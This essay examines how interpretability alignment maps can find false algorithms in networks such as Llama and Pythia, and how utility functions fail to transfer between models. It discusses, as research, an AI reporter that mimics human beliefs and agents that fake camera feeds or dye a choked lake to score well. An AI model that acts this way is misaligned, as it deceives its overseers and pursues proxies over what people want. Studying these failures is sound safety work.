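Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment on indirect object identification with Pythia 410M, this time using separate sets of names to train and test the alignment map. The RevNet map then failed on the untrained model but still had perfect IIA on the fully trained model, where a linear map also did reasonably well.

Unlike the original test, a test with new names therefore separates a model that can do the task from one that can't, and it is easy to run. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes such a test for the same task, with names and objects in its private test set that do not appear in the public data.

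But testing on new names detects a map only if it has memorised the old ones. In the hierarchical equality and distributive law tasks, every object is a list of random numbers, so almost every test input is new. A RevNet still scored well on a random network in the first task and for the wrong algorithm in the second. A map that has itself learned a general rule can pass any test on new inputs of the same kind.

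No finite test could close this gap completely, as a short argument in the comments under *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, a LessWrong post, shows. If an algorithm is a valid abstraction of a network on inputs 1 to n, we can define a second network that matches the first on those inputs but gives an output inconsistent with the algorithm on input n + 1. The algorithm is then a valid abstraction of the second network on the first n inputs, but not on all n + 1. The post's author rightly finds this unsurprising, since the same is true of any generalisation from a limited number of cases. The argument applies to linear maps as much as to any others.

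The post itself makes a different complaint, using the example of a model with two inputs that are always equal, only one of which affects the output. The author builds a valid abstraction in which the output seems to depend on the other input. One commenter proposes adding the condition that the inputs are equal, but the author replies that the abstraction would then predict every output correctly and still misdescribe how the model works. In this example we could find out which input affects the output by changing one at a time, but in a large network we may not know which inputs have always varied together.

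### Implementation without explanation

Geiger and colleagues respond to the triviality theorem by keeping the permissive definition of implementation, which they are inclined to accept even with no limit on the alignment map because it guarantees a kind of control. For every "what if" question about the algorithm, some operation on the network has the corresponding effect, and we can change one variable while leaving the others alone. But they deny that every true claim of implementation explains much.

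They illustrate this with a second circuit for the equality task. In the original circuit, B1 and B2 each compare one pair of inputs, and C compares the results. In the second circuit, D1 compares A1 with A2, D2 computes the final answer from all four inputs, and C copies D2. No part of this circuit compares A3 with A4 separately, and D1 has no effect on the output. But D1 and D2 are equal exactly when A3 and A4 are equal, so we can let D1 stand for B1 and "D1 equals D2" stand for B2 = 1. Described this way, the second circuit implements the first.

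This requires a strange set of interventions. To set B1 to 1 in the second circuit, we have to hold D1 at 1 and also replace D2's rule with one that compares only A3 and A4, which adds a comparison the circuit lacks. Geiger and colleagues acknowledge the strong intuition that the second circuit does not really run the original algorithm, but they take that intuition to be about good explanation.

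Geiger and colleagues think a good explanation should help us predict what a system will do with new inputs, after further training, or on a task that nobody has specified completely. Suppose a child sees two shapes and two faces, and can tell whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or neither does. If the child makes the three comparisons in the original circuit, and can also tell an upward arrow from a downward one, we should expect the child to succeed when arrows replace the faces. Geiger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Huang and others that used linear maps in a similar way. After locating an algorithm's variables in a language model, Huang's group could better predict how the model would do on variants of the task. For example, a question about whether a price lies between two numbers might be changed to give the price in Turkish lira.

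This standard can favour an algorithm with a lower IIA. If a network makes one mistake, an algorithm with the same mistake built in will fit it perfectly. The version without the mistake fits slightly worse, but it may predict more, and it lets us say that the network has misrepresented something.

The reply concedes a good deal to Putnam. If implementation is so easy to achieve, then the thesis that the right computation suffices for a mind faces the same problem with neural networks as with rocks. The concession matters less for interpretability research, because researchers can test whether a map yields predictions. Control is a weaker reason to favor a map than it sounds, since in the XOR example we had control only because our map performed the algorithm's computation.

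### What linear maps can and cannot find

The linear maps that Sutter and colleagues used were rotations, possibly combined with a reflection. Such maps preserve all lengths and angles, whereas a general invertible linear map can stretch and skew the space.

The usual argument for linear maps is that later layers can easily use any information that a weighted sum of activations can recover. The experiments offer some support, since linear maps tracked Pythia 410M's progress and favoured the right algorithm for the distributive law. But in Pythia the linear map's IIA sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy on the task, so Sutter and colleagues suspect that even a linear map may learn part of the task. They are inclined to conclude that the model represents the information linearly, but say they cannot formalise this intuition.

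We can prove one limit on linear maps in a few lines. Treat Geiger's second circuit as a small network that outputs 1 if some weighted sum of its activations is above a threshold t. When a linear map swaps B1, the new sum has two parts, P from the source and R from the base. Write P₁ and P₀ for sources in which B1 is 1 and 0, and R₁ and R₀ for bases in which B2 is 1 and 0. The output should be 1 when B1 and B2 are equal, so we need

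P₁ + R₁ > t and P₀ + R₀ > t,

P₁ + R₀ ≤ t and P₀ + R₁ ≤ t.

The first line implies that the four numbers add up to more than 2t, and the second implies that they add up to at most 2t, so no linear map can meet all four conditions. As most people would expect, the second circuit therefore does not implement the first under this restriction.

The same proof applies to any layer from which a network gets a yes-or-no answer by comparing a weighted sum with a threshold, and the last hidden layer of a classifier is usually such a layer. If the network for hierarchical equality worked this way, a rotation of its third layer could get at most three in four of these swaps right, whatever the layer contained. The rotations' low scores there may therefore be due more to the limits of rotations than to the network.

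Some networks also store information in ways that linear maps miss. Csordás and others trained small recurrent networks to repeat a sequence of symbols. Geiger and colleagues describe how, in these networks, the direction of a vector encodes the symbol and its order of magnitude encodes the position. If the same symbol occurs at two positions, both occurrences are stored along the same line. According to Geiger and colleagues, nobody had yet found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model. If such variables exist, a researcher who allows only linear maps will conclude that they are absent.

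### A neuron that controls nothing

Linear maps can also find variables that a network doesn't use. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) begins with a thought experiment about a language model that correctly continues "the key" with "is" and "the keys" with "are". The thought experiment adds a neuron whose activation is −1 for a masculine subject and +1 for a feminine one. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so adding it can't change the model's behaviour.

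We can now test the absurd rule that a masculine subject takes a singular verb and a feminine subject a plural one. Suppose the same layer has a direction for grammatical number, with singular subjects at −0.5 and plural subjects at 0.5, and the model writes "are" when this coordinate is above 0. If we list the gender neuron first, "the man" is at (−1, −0.5) and "the woman" is at (1, −0.5), so they differ by (2, 0).

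A rotation can give us a new coordinate that runs halfway between the two axes, along (1, 1)/√2. When we swap that coordinate, the base moves by the part of the difference that lies along it:

[(2, 0) · (1, 1)/√2] × (1, 1)/√2 = √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (1, 1).

"The man" moves to (0, 0.5), and the verb changes to "are". The change in the number coordinate is what changes the verb. We used the neuron only to choose the direction of the move, but it now appears to control the verb even though it has no effect on anything.

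| Base | Source | State after the swap | Model's verb | Verb under the absurd rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The man | The woman | (0, 0.5) | are | are |
| The woman | The man | (0, −1.5) | is | is |
| The man | Another masculine subject | (−1, −0.5) | is | is |
| The woman | Another feminine subject | (1, −0.5) | is | are |

Only the last row shows the error, and that row is the model's ordinary answer. Researchers who test only swaps between different genders would find perfect agreement with the rule. Sutter, Yao and colleagues included swaps within a gender in their experiments but counted them as successful if the verb's probability did not change, so this error would not appear there either.

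A rotation can create such effects only within limits, because it reads and writes along the same direction. At an angle θ to the gender axis, the swap changes the number coordinate by 2 sin θ cos θ, or sin 2θ, which is never more than 1. If singular subjects were at −1.5, no rotation would get "the man" past 0. A general linear map can read along one direction, r, and write along another, w, provided that r · w = 1:

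new state = base + [r · (source − base)] w.

With r = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1.5), "the man" moves by (2, 3), from (−1, −1.5) to (1, 1.5). If plural subjects have a second coordinate of 1.5, the new state is exactly the one for "the women".

Sutter, Yao and colleagues call the result a parasite feature, and they prove that such features exist under fairly general conditions. There must be a discriminative direction, on which all inputs with some property lie above δ_disc and all others below −δ_disc. There must also be a steering direction, on which the model gives one output above δ_steer and the other below −δ_steer. Let k be the distance that a swap moves the state along the steering direction for each unit of difference along the discriminative one. When the two directions are at right angles, an invertible linear map can do the job if some k satisfies

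(ε_max + δ_steer) / 2δ_disc < k < ε_gap / ε_spread.

Here ε_max is the greatest distance of any state from zero along the steering direction, ε_gap is the smallest distance between a state and the steering threshold, and ε_spread is the largest difference between two inputs of the same class along the discriminative direction. The lower limit ensures that a swap between classes goes far enough, while the upper limit keeps a swap within a class, which the map amplifies by the same factor, from going too far.

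Suppose that the gender neuron varies between 0.9 and 1.1 for feminine subjects and between −1.1 and −0.9 for masculine ones, that every singular subject is at −1.5, and that δ_steer is 0.5. Then k must be more than (1.5 + 0.5)/1.8, or about 1.1, and less than 1/0.2, or 5. The corresponding theorem for rotations requires δ_disc to be greater than ε_max + δ_steer, but here δ_disc is 0.9 and the sum is 2. The theorem also requires the states within each class to lie close together along both directions.

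Both proofs treat a swap within a class as correct if the output stays the same. This is right only if the model's ordinary output already agrees with the algorithm's, so the theorems need that agreement as a further assumption. The assumption fails for the rule about gender, but not for a task the model can do.

### Interpretability illusions

Sutter, Yao and colleagues relate their result to an earlier dispute. In 2024 Makelov and others described "interpretability illusions", which also combine two directions. One separates the inputs but lies in the null space, the set of directions in which changes do not affect later computation. The other can steer the output but is dormant, because the inputs do not normally differ along it. Makelov's group argued that an intervention that relies on the null space is unfaithful to the model. Wu and others, including Makelov's co-author Atticus Geiger,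 replied that a genuine representation may lie partly in the null space.

Wu's reply seems right but incomplete. A network might store a variable twice, in two neurons that are both 0 or both 1, while the next layer reads only the first neuron. The natural direction for this variable is again (1, 1)/√2, and half of it is in the null space. But the two states differ by (1, 1), and the swap moves the base by the same amount, so it produces the state that the source would have produced. With the gender neuron, the inputs differed by (2, 0), but the swap still moved the state by (1, 1), which introduced a change in number that was not in the inputs. This change is a better reason for distrust than the null space itself.

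Parasite features fit this diagnosis. Their discriminative direction need not be in the null space, since the model may use gender to choose pronouns, and their steering direction may be one that the model normally uses. Makelov's illusions are then a special case. For the same reason, checking whether a swap puts the model into a state it never enters by itself can miss some bad maps. The rotation would fail that check, because the gender neuron is never at 0. The general linear map produces the state for "the women", which is the wrong state to reach from "the man" and "the woman", but it would pass because that state is ordinary.

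### Does Llama carry the one?

Sutter, Yao and colleagues used maps only slightly more flexible than rotations to look for parasite features in real models. Each map rotates the whole layer, then applies an invertible linear map to only two of the resulting coordinates. The researchers then swapped one of these two coordinates.

They tried the rule about gender and verbs on Pythia 1B, with 400 pairs of sentences for training the map and 50 for testing it. The more flexible maps had a strong effect on the verb, and rotations had a weaker one. The flexible maps had a similar advantage in Qwen2 1.5B, but in GPT-2 Medium a rotation did just as well. In GPT-2 Medium's best layer, the rotation multiplied the odds of the verb that the rule required by about 12. Rotations may therefore find parasite features in practice too, though the researchers leave open whether this explains the result.

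The researchers found a more deceptive case in two-digit addition, which Llama 3.1 8B gets right more than 99% of the time. *MIB* proposed a plausible algorithm that adds the ones digits, records whether there is a one to carry, and adds any carry to the tens. There is a carry in 27 + 64 but not in 18 + 11, so swapping the carry from the second problem into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations could not locate the carry, but the slightly more flexible linear maps could, and they worked on problems that were not in the training data. With a plausible algorithm and an accurate model, that result would normally be enough to claim that Llama carries the one.

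Sutter, Yao and colleagues doubt it for several reasons, the most persuasive being that they could use the same information to change the answer by other amounts. They trained maps on nine false rules, in which a carry changes the answer by 1, by 2, and so on up to 9, and each rule reached an IIA of at least 96.6%. Since we do not believe that Llama adds seven when it carries, similar success with ten is poor evidence that it adds ten by this route.

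They also removed the two-dimensional subspace that their map had found. Accuracy on addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, whereas removing random two-dimensional subspaces left it at 99.12% ± 0.13. A swap in the subspace the map found can control the tens digit, but the model's addition hardly depends on it. Removing it lowered accuracy slightly more than removing random subspaces did, so it may contribute slightly.

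This test can also miss something the model uses, because language models sometimes compensate for a missing component, as the researchers point out. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) describes a related problem, that counterfactual tests overlook causes when several are each sufficient for the same effect. If Llama kept the carry in two places and either was enough, we could remove one without changing any answers, even though the model normally used both. A large drop in accuracy is good evidence that a model uses something, but because of these problems, a small drop is weaker evidence that it doesn't.

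Finally, they moved the model's state to points all over the two-dimensional subspace and recorded how the answers changed. For genuine subject-verb agreement, singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs, respectively. In the addition task, problems with and without a carry were neatly separated, but along a direction that didn't change the answer, and all of them lay in a region where the answer stayed the same. Llama could still have a variable for the carry in non-linear form, as the researchers accept.

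Another of their tasks shows why testing a map on new vocabulary is not enough to expose a false rule. They asked Llama for the sentiment of sentences such as "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding", which depends on the adjectives. They then trained a map on the rule that entertainment is positive and food is negative. The test used none of the nouns or adjectives from the training data, so memorised words could not help. Swaps still made the word that the rule required about 37 times more probable relative to the alternative. The map used a real distinction between food and entertainment and a real way to change the model's verdict, and its only fault was connecting the two. Checking the model's ordinary answers would have exposed the false rule, since Llama doesn't call a good breakfast negative, but the same check can't help with addition.

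### Several algorithms for one network

Maxime Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that researchers can align many different algorithms with the same network, a finding that both groups led by Sutter cite. This is sometimes harmless. For example, a network that computes both equalities in the hierarchical task also computes the left one, so the two algorithms that scored well in its first layer do not conflict. Chalmers accepted that one machine could implement several automata in this sense. Multiple alignments become a problem when the algorithms conflict, as the two for the distributive law do.

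Finding that only one algorithm fits a network would not show that the network really implements it either. Sutter, Yao and colleagues note that the only alignment that fits could still be parasitic. Conversely, several algorithms may fit even when one of the alignments is genuine, because each parasite feature adds another.

One response is to limit the complexity of the map. Researchers faced the same choice with probes, small models that learn to predict a variable from a network's activations. A powerful enough probe may learn to compute the variable instead of reading it from the activations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues list several remedies from that literature, such as measuring how much a probe can memorise, plotting its accuracy against its complexity, and choosing probes by description length, but they say the debate was never resolved. Plotting accuracy against complexity seems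 the most useful remedy for alignment maps because it does not require a cut-off. For Pythia 410M, such a plot would show the smallest successful map shrinking as the model learned.

Limiting the complexity of alignment maps would not have prevented the mistake about the carry. The extra linear step, as the researchers set it up, adds three adjustable numbers to a rotation that already has thousands, so any limit that allows the rotation will almost certainly allow the extra step too. Aaronson's limit on how much computing a map may do has the same weakness, because the map does no arithmetic and Llama does all the computation that distinguishes problems with a carry from those without one.

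Testing whether the same class of maps also supports a false claim is more informative. The rule about adding seven provided this test for Llama, and the untrained Pythia models provided it for indirect object identification. Networks trained to use a known algorithm allow a stricter test. In the experiment on the distributive law, linear maps clearly separated the right algorithm from its rival, but a RevNet barely did. An IIA of 95% would therefore be some evidence for an algorithm if the map were linear, but almost none if it were a RevNet. The carry result suggests repeating the comparison for each new task, because a class of maps that separates two algorithms in a small network may not do so in Llama.

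## What a map must preserve before it can carry a utility function

A wrong map of Llama's arithmetic misleads the researchers who rely on it. A wrong map inside an agent can change what the agent does. If U is a utility function on the states of a coarse model and f maps microstates to those states, the translated utility function gives each microstate x the value

U(f(x)).

An agent that plans in terms of microstates then prefers actions that lead to higher values. As the four-state counter showed, swapping the labels in f can reverse the agent's preferences even if U stays the same.

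### Flourishing and Ruin

Suppose a coarse model has two states, Flourishing and Ruin, and each state always leads to itself. Flourishing has utility 1 and Ruin has utility 0.

We can map every microstate in any physical history of seven moments, such as Putnam's rock between 12:00 and 12:07, to Flourishing. The equation of the simple mapping account, f(next(x)) = step(f(x)), then holds throughout, and the history scores 7. If we instead map every microstate to Ruin, the equation still holds and the same history scores 0. Putnam's argument requires a rock that never repeats a microstate, but these maps work even if microstates repeat.

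The same problem arises for an agent with ten possible actions. If each action leads to a separate history, we can label each history good or bad independently, which gives 2^10 = 1,024 maps. Every way of sorting the ten actions into good and bad matches one of these maps.

Strong conditionals, which must hold however a system came to be in its state, remove most of this freedom. Suppose the agent has just dug a shallow lake. Planting reeds will make the lake clear, and spreading fertiliser will choke it with algae. After that, the weather can move the lake between any two clear microstates or between any two choked ones, but nothing moves it from one group to the other. All the clear microstates must now share a label, and so must all the choked ones. If we must also use both labels, two maps remain.

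| | Clear lake | Choked lake | Action the agent prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First map | Flourishing, 1 | Ruin, 0 | Plant reeds |
| Second map | Ruin, 0 | Flourishing, 1 | Spread fertiliser |

Both maps satisfy every strong conditional, but they give the agent opposite preferences. Nothing in the coarse model rules out either map, because the model contains only two states that never change, and "Flourishing" and "Ruin" are just labels for them. Readers will reject the second map because they know what the words mean, but those meanings aren't part of the model.

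### Symmetries of the coarse model

A symmetry of a model is a way of exchanging its states that leaves its table correct. In symbols, it is a one-to-one function σ from the model's states to themselves for which σ(step(s)) = step(σ(s)). If a map f satisfies the equation, then f followed by σ satisfies it too:

σ(f(next(x))) = σ(step(f(x))) = step(σ(f(x))).

So we can't use the coarse model's predictions to choose between these two maps. Matching those predictions determines the translated utility function at best up to the symmetries of the coarse model. A symmetry is harmless if it exchanges only states with the same utility. We can't rule out harmful symmetries by requiring the map to preserve utility, because the microstates have no utility until we choose a map.

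A less symmetrical model can rule out swapping the labels, but as Newman pointed out to Russell, a structure doesn't determine which things have it. Suppose Flourishing turns into Ruin if the agent does nothing, and no action turns Ruin back. Swapping the labels no longer preserves the table. But an iron gate beside the lake follows the same pattern, since it rusts through if neglected and never recovers. If the model doesn't specify which physical action counts as care, we can map a sound gate to Flourishing, and the agent will paint the gate and ignore the lake.

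This is one reason for saying "at best". Shagrir's gate computes AND or OR depending on where we divide its voltages, so it also has rival maps that we couldn't produce by swapping labels.

### What the other restrictions leave

The independence condition applies only to models with several components, so suppose there are two lakes, north and south, each either Flourishing or in Ruin. If we treat this model as four unstructured states with no transitions between them, it has 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 symmetries. If each component must correspond to its own lake, only eight remain, because we can swap the labels for either lake and swap the lakes themselves. Swapping the lakes doesn't change the utility function if the agent just wants as many flourishing lakes as possible. Swapping the labels still leaves four different utility functions, one of which is highest when both lakes are in Ruin.

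A preference for simple maps excludes those that list a label for each of a great many histories, but it barely distinguishes the two maps of a single lake. Both use the same two groups of microstates, and exchanging the labels adds a few bits at most to the description. A limit on how much the map may compute doesn't separate them either, because exchanging two labels takes very little computation. Without the rule that we must use both labels, a preference for simplicity would favor maps that give everything the same label.

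Fixing the inputs and outputs rules out more maps. Suppose that the coarse model includes what the agent sees, blue water in Flourishing and green water in Ruin, and that the map may not reinterpret colours. The second map then fails. However, a clear lake and a choked lake that somebody has dyed blue look the same to the agent, so a map that labels both as Flourishing passes. An agent with that map might dye a choked lake instead of clearing it with reeds if dye is cheaper.

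If we test only predictions, both maps pass on every new lake. If people have labelled some cases, a single clear lake labelled "Flourishing" is enough to rule out the second map, because every other clear microstate must have the same label. Human labels don't help with cases that people misjudge, such as the dyed lake, and the experiments on parasite features showed that a map can generalise well for the wrong reasons.

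### De Blanc's method

Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* proposes a procedure that finds the map by comparing an old model with a new one. In each model, the agent takes an action, the model moves to a hidden state, and that state produces a sensation. The matrix Tˣ contains the probabilities of moving between states after action x, and the matrix A contains the probability of each sensation in each state. Both models must have the same actions and sensations.

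The map φ takes each state of the new model to a probability distribution over the states of the old one, so the translated utility of a new state is the average of the old utilities, weighted by that distribution. A second map, ψ, goes the other way. De Blanc writes it as φ⁻¹, though it need not be a true inverse. To test the pair, we translate a new state into the old model, predict the result of an action there, and translate the prediction back. The result should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold when we start from the old model, and the two models should also agree about sensations.

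De Blanc measures the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as the second becomes a worse approximation of the first. With subscript 0 for the old model and 1 for the new one, the procedure looks for the φ and ψ that minimise

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ).

The formula printed in the paper has an extra factor in the two terms with A that makes the matrix sizes incompatible. The version here follows the paper's description in words.

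De Blanc's example is an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right and see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to be at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc searched for a map from ten random starting points, found several local optima, and kept the best one. That map matches each end to the same end and splits the new middle cell about equally between the two old middle cells. The translated utility is 1 at the right end and 0 everywhere else, as most people would expect.

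The split does no harm because both old middle cells have utility 0. If the agent had wanted to stand in the third of the four cells, the same map would give the fourth of the five new cells a utility of 1 and the middle one a utility of 0.496. The middle value seems a sensible compromise when a new cell resembles two old cells about equally.

De Blanc's method has no such compromise for two whole maps that score equally well. The problem doesn't arise in the corridor, because the agent's actions and sensations distinguish left from right, but it can arise in the lake. If we treat "clear" and "choked" as single states, let the agent's only action be to wait, and let both states look the same, then the right map and the reversed one both have a mismatch of exactly zero. A map that splits each lake state evenly between Flourishing and Ruin has a mismatch of at least 4 bits, so the criterion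 rejects it. Which of the two tied maps the search settled on would depend on where it started. Averaging the utilities they give would assign one half to both lake states, leaving the agent with no preference between them.

This follows from de Blanc's first requirement, that the map should depend only on the structure of the models and not on their labels. He presents the method as ad hoc and says it is computationally intractable for large models. He also considers avoiding translation altogether by defining utility on the agent's sensations, which stay the same when the model changes. He rejects this because a reward signal is only a proxy for the changes in the world that the agent's builders want.

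### What is true and what people would believe

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, study a version of the dyed lake. An AI operates a vault that contains a diamond. One part of the AI, the predictor, predicts what a camera will show after a given series of actions. People want to know whether the diamond will really be there, so they train another part, the reporter, to answer questions about what the predictor has inferred.

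The human model is coarser than the predictor's. Its variable for the diamond's location has values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's bag", whereas the predictor may record what is at each point in space. The reporter should find the diamond among those points and translate its position into human terms. Christiano and colleagues call a reporter that does this the direct translator. Another possible reporter, the human simulator, takes only the actions and the video from the predictor and works out what a person who saw them would believe.

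If people train the reporter only on cases they can judge correctly, the two fit the data equally well because they give the same answers. If people make mistakes in the training data, the human simulator fits better because it reproduces those mistakes. The two give different answers when a thief swaps the diamond for a fake that nobody could detect. An agent that maximises U over the human simulator's answers has a reason to fake what the camera shows.

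Interventions don't obviously settle which map is right. Suppose somebody removes the diamond but leaves the camera showing it. Only the direct translator's answer changes. But under the human simulator's map, a physical change counts as removing the diamond if it makes the video show an empty pedestal, and that change has the effects people expect. To object that this isn't what "removing the diamond" means, we have to decide which physical changes count, and that decision is part of choosing a map.

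Christiano and colleagues therefore consider penalising features that only the human simulator should have. They find a possible way around each penalty.

| What the training penalises | Why this might favour the direct translator | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | The simulator has to contain a whole human model | If the predictor is large enough, translating from it takes a longer description |
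| Computation time | The translator can reuse what the predictor has already inferred | The training questions may require little inference in the human model |
| Reliance on the predictor's last steps | The simulator has to wait for the finished video | Once a thief has tampered with the camera, it is already clear what people will believe |
| Working with many different predictors | The simulator needs only the video, which any predictor supplies | A reporter can recognise the intended predictor and answer nonsense for the rest |
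| Inconsistency between cases | The simulator considers each video separately | A reporter can work out which answers would look consistent to people |

Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* adds the idea of rewarding reporters whose answers vary more. A reporter can get around this by using the predictor's state as a random seed to choose one of the situations compatible with the video. Its answers would then vary with the predictor's state without describing it.

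These counterexamples are weaker than the two maps of the lake, which tie exactly whatever the evidence. The table lists ways a penalty might fail for some conceivable predictor. Christiano and colleagues look for strategies that work in the worst case, so they don't claim that ordinary training would produce a human simulator. They thought penalties on computation time gave the direct translator a real advantage, and they were unsure whether the problem had any fundamental difficulty. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at about 50%.

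### Can behaviour show what people want?

We might watch what people do instead of asking them for labels. If everyone who digs a lake plants reeds, they presumably prefer clear lakes. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that this inference depends on an assumption about how well people pursue their aims.

We can describe a person by a reward function R, which says what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy, a choice of action for every situation. Even if we know the whole policy π, we learn only that p(R) = π. Any reward function is compatible with this, because the planner might ignore R and always produce π. Without some assumption about the planner, an AI that picks a compatible R and maximises it may cause an outcome at least half as bad as the worst possible one.

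Armstrong and Mindermann list three such contrived explanations that are hardly longer than a description of the policy itself, so simplicity does not exclude them, though one would expect it to.

| Planner | Reward | The person who plants reeds |
|---|---|---|
| Follows π whatever the reward | Always 0 | Wants nothing and acts from habit |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing what π prescribes | Wants only to do what she does |
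| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for doing what π prescribes | Dislikes everything she does and does it for that reason |

A short program can build each of these from π. Any other explanation must contain enough information to produce π, so none can be much simpler than these.

Another of their results is the counterpart of exchanging Flourishing and Ruin. Define the planner −p by (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then

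(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π.

If a person wants clear lakes and plans sensibly, an almost equally simple explanation of her behavior is that she wants choked lakes and always chooses the worst way to get them.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation we would find reasonable is more complex than these, because it has to specify every human bias in detail, including why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Judgements about what is rational also vary between cultures, and even for one person over time. This conjecture is the weakest part of the paper, because a reasonable explanation may be very complex and still be the simplest one. The contrived explanations all contain π, and the shortest way to write down π might be to write down the person's real planner and reward and then run them. In that case the contrived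 explanations would be slightly longer than the reasonable one.

A physicist who only wants predictions loses nothing if a theory contains two minus signs that cancel out. The signs matter here because we want to take R out of the explanation and give it to an agent to maximise. This difference is a reply to the objection that the argument would undermine physics, where simplicity is a good guide even though we could split the history of the universe into empty initial conditions and a "law" that lists every event.

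The result about −R doesn't depend on the conjecture. It allows one explanation to be a few bits shorter than the other, and under a standard simplicity prior a ten-bit difference gives odds of about a thousand to one. But which explanation is shorter depends on whether maximising or minimising happens to be shorter to describe in our language, which is a poor reason to favour the explanation that the system aims for clear lakes.

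Asking people what they want is not enough either, because talking is behaviour and so is already part of π. Someone who always defeated her own aims might also misreport them, so we can take her at her word only if we assume that she is sincere. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative and think that people must share many of them, since we often agree about what others want. One modest assumption is that people usually get more of what they want than they would by acting at random. This excludes the reversed explanation and two of the three in the table. It doesn't exclude the explanation that a person wants only to do what she does, because then she always succeeds. We could exclude that one too by assuming that people care about the lake and not just about their own movements.

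### Concepts that two models share

In the lake example, shared observations separated the two maps better than structure did. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves that shared observations guarantee a translation under certain conditions. Two agents make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different hidden variables. The first agent wants to be sure that her variable, Λ, is a function of the second agent's variable, whatever that variable is.

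Each agent's hidden variable is assumed to fully explain how X₁ and X₂ are related, so that once we know its value, neither observation gives any further information about the other. The first agent is then guaranteed that her variable, Λ, is a function of the second agent's variable exactly when Λ can be worked out from either observation alone. This condition is necessary because the second agent might use X₁ or X₂ itself as the hidden variable. It is sufficient because the second agent's variable must contain any information that both observations contain.

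The temperature of a gas comes close to meeting both conditions. Any sizeable chunk gives nearly the same estimate of the temperature, and distant chunks have little else in common. De Blanc's opening example is an agent that has to keep a region at a certain temperature and then switches from classical to quantum physics. If the new theory explains the same observations, the theorem implies that temperature can be recovered from it, at least approximately. The map between the theories can't swap hot and cold either, because both theories make the same predictions about the chunks.

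Variables of this kind don't always exist, and flourishing may not be one, since looking at one street rarely settles how a whole city is doing. The diamond is a more worrying case, because if a thief can fool both cameras, neither camera's picture determines whether the diamond is there. The theorem allows for small errors, and if the diamond is missing one time in a thousand when it appears on screen, the remaining uncertainty is only about 0.011 bits. But that figure is an average over what the agents expect to happen, and an agent that maximised what the cameras showed would search for the rare cases where the diamond appears on screen but is missing.

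Other recent definitions also specify what a translation must preserve. In *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025), a sound translation preserves concepts, so that "red" and the Latin "rubrum" apply to the same objects. This excludes the second map of the lake once somebody points to a flourishing lake, but it excludes the human simulator only if the objects include cases that people misjudge. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) separates an ontology, which describes what happens, from a function that gives a person's beliefs after an observation. Its linear ontology translation must turn one ontology's description into another's, as the direct translator does, but we still have to find that translation using cases that people can describe.

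*RoleWorld* (2026) carries predictions, but not values, from one environment to another. It keeps a set of roles and the rules that govern them, and uses feedback to revise its estimates of which things play which roles in the new environment. Roles alone would not distinguish the two lakes, because neither lake changes.

Sometimes the new model has no counterpart for an old state. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that concepts split and merge as people revise their explanations. If Flourishing splits into two finer states, the agent can give both a utility of 1. If the new model merges a state that used to count as Flourishing with one that used to count as Ruin, no utility function on the new model can give them different values, and a probabilistic map like de Blanc's can only average their utilities. Somebody then has to decide what the merged state is worth.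 *Constituting What Counts* recommends planning for this by building a meeting point between the model's picture of the world and the human one, so that what people care about still constrains the model.
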